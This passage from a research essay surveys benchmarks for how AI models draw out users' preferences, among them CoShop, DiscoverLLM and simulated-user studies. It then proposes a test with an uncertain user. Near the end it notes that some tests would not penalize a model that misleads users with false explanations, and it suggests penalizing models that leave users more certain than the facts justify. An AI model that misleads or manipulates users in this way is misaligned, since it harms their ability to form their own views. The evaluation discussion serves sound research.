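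When models could recommend several options and were judged by the best one, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, though it had uncovered only 15 per cent of the preferences. Claude uncovered 42 per cent and scored 0.61. Offering a long list had partly substituted for finding out what the traveller wanted. That may be good enough for hotels, where the traveller can look through the list and choose, but not for restocking a valley, where people can't try several ways and keep the best result. Developers have since replaced all these models too. The low asking rates in VagueBench suggest that newer models still tend to answer before asking, but the two tests differ too much to compare their scores.

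### Users who cannot answer yet

All these tests assume that the user will know the answer when a good question comes. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, drop this assumption. They divide the features of a product into three types, borrowed from economics:

- A user can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as somebody asks.
- For an *experience* feature, the user has to see examples.
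- A *credence* feature, such as the difference between two fabrics, needs an explanation before the user can have a view.

The type depends on the person. Someone who wants a valley to be wild may have a firm view on footpaths but need photographs to judge a half-restored meadow, and may not care whether a herbicide kills soil fungi until they hear about them.

In the CoShop test, a model talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items, from which the shopper picks one. The target is an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The shopper starts out aware of only a few of the preferences that point to it, and the right kind of message from the model makes the shopper aware of more. Asking about a credence feature doesn't help, however well the model words the question.

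Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3 per cent of the time when it had all the preferences from the start. After a conversation, the shopper ended up with the target only 27.6 per cent of the time. With GPT-5.2, shoppers who could answer any question ended up with the target 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations. GPT-5.2 had the best result in any single category, 56 per cent on clothes, but the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini had the best average over the three categories, 36 per cent.

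GPT-5.2 did worse partly because it ended conversations too soon, stopping after two turns in 37 per cent of them. A fifth of its questions asked the shopper to confirm something they had already said. The models' instructions summarized the three types of feature, but no model offered the explanations that credence features need. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, the shopper chose correctly 46 per cent of the time instead of 36. The test itself may have caused some of the failures, because the program that identified which feature a question was about was right only 74 per cent of the time.

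Saracay and colleagues tested their account of shoppers with 25 people, who answered questions about ten features of a sweater. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after asking for examples and 75 per cent after asking for an explanation. However, the study counted any written preference, and someone who is shown three necklines and names one may have discovered a taste or made up an answer to finish the task.

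*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to train models for writing and drawing. The simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from vague to specific. The user may at first know only that a poem should include an animal, then realize from a draft about a dog that the animal should be a pet, and later settle on a cat. Asking what kind of pet they want does not work until the model has shown them the right possibility. The model earns a reward for each wish it helps the user discover.

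On creative writing, this training raised the share of wishes that Qwen3-8B uncovered from 39.0 per cent, with a helpful instruction but no training, to 45.2 per cent. The share excludes wishes that all or none of the tested models uncovered. Kim and colleagues also tested the model from *CollabLLM* (2025), an earlier method that trains a model to collaborate with its user, mainly by asking clarifying questions. In all three kinds of task, it uncovered slightly fewer wishes than the untrained Llama-3.1-8B it was based on, partly because the test's simulated users cannot answer most open questions.

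Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write with one of three models. Of the people who used the newly trained model, 84 per cent rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the untrained model and 72 per cent for the one with the helpful instruction. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between 84 and 80 per cent is one person out of 25. The ratings are therefore little evidence that the training helped real users, though users of the trained model also tended to finish sooner and were satisfied earlier in the conversation.

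### What simulated users leave out

Researchers simulate users because a program can hold thousands of conversations at little cost, and a model's guesses can be checked against the program's hidden preferences. But simulated users are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared the two in customer service. The AI agents succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with real people and more often with most of the simulated customers, up to 77.8 per cent. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at once, tolerated the agent's mistakes and never showed real frustration.

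Changing the instructions may not close the gap between simulated and real users. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model playing someone who searches for information wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Even when the model was told to be terse and shown real messages, a program trained to spot simulated sessions could still do so easily. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulated users behaved very differently from real users in coding and writing.

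The main limit of these tests for learning concepts is that the correct answers are fixed, and giving simulated users more lifelike manners would not change that. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), the simulated user looks up each answer in a profile and replies "No Preference" if it isn't there. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) includes a type of software customer called the "Mind Changer", but the program that plays this customer still answers from one fixed document of requirements. In *AcCoRD* (2026), some preferences appear only after the AI raises the subject. A second program checks the simulated user's replies for inconsistencies, such as accepting an option that violates a firm preference, though a real user might do this after reconsidering the preference.

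CoShop and DiscoverLLM also have fixed keys. Their users become aware of more preferences as they talk, but never lose or revise one. Kim and colleagues defend this with their own study, in which only 4 of 75 conversations contained a real reversal. That supports the assumption for short writing tasks, which took about 15 minutes, but people may reverse themselves more often about something they have to live with. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their model can only bring out wishes the user was already disposed to have, not steer the user towards new ones. Under CoShop's rules, as Saracay and colleagues state them, even a false explanation of a fabric would lead the shopper to the right preference. A model trained or tested with such users is therefore not penalized for misleading them. Kosoy added debate to her scheme because of the danger that users would be misled.

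The preferences are also expressed in terms already available to the model. In Zou and colleagues' game, the model gets the full list of attributes and must infer only the weights, much as the robot in CIRL is given the set Θ and must infer θ. The shoppers' features are columns in a catalogue. A high score on these tests would show that a model can find out which of several familiar things a user wants, but not that it can learn what "wild" means to someone who uses the word in a way that is new to the model.

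### A test with an uncertain user and a missing concept

No published test appears to combine an uncertain user with a concept that the AI lacks. CoShop comes closest to having an uncertain user, but its shopper lacks a concept that the model has. The robot in the granny smith example lacked the concept, but its teacher knew exactly which apples were granny smiths.

An uncertain user would be fairly easy to simulate by making the hidden quantity the user's own probability for each meaning. The test could then pair the user who is 75 per cent sure of "untouched" with one who definitely means "untouched" but misspeaks a quarter of the time. The two sound alike if the model only asks which meaning they intend. With the same rewards as before, the model should restock half the valley for the unsure user, which is worth 0.75, and leave it alone for the one who misspeaks, which is worth 0.9.

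A model that leaves the valley alone for both users earns 0.7 and 0.9, an average of 0.8. A model that asks how sure each user is can tell them apart, and averages 0.825. Because the difference is so small, training on the final reward would do little to teach the model to ask this question, which is how self-locking starts. The test should therefore also score the model's estimate of the user's probability directly.

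It is harder to find a concept that the model lacks, since language models have read about almost everything. The testers would need a concept that people can apply consistently but cannot define briefly, perhaps local herders' judgement of which meadows are "right". An invented word for meadows that are both unsprayed and grazed would not work, because the model could work out its meaning from words it knows. The testers would first have to show that the model gets many cases wrong when it relies on the nearest familiar concept, and then see whether a conversation improves its judgements of meadows that the conversation did not cover. If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is correct, such a concept may be hard to find.

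The simulated user would also have to be open to bad influence. Suppose an accurate report on the valley's history should move the user from 75 per cent to either 95 or 15, depending on what it contains, while a one-sided description always moves them to 95. The test could then penalize a model that left the user more certain than the facts justify. But the testers would have to write the rule for how the user reacts, and a model's score would mean little unless real people react similarly. Rahman and colleagues' experiment measured how far a conversation shifted people's stated values and how soon the shift disappeared, so its figures offer a starting point for that rule.
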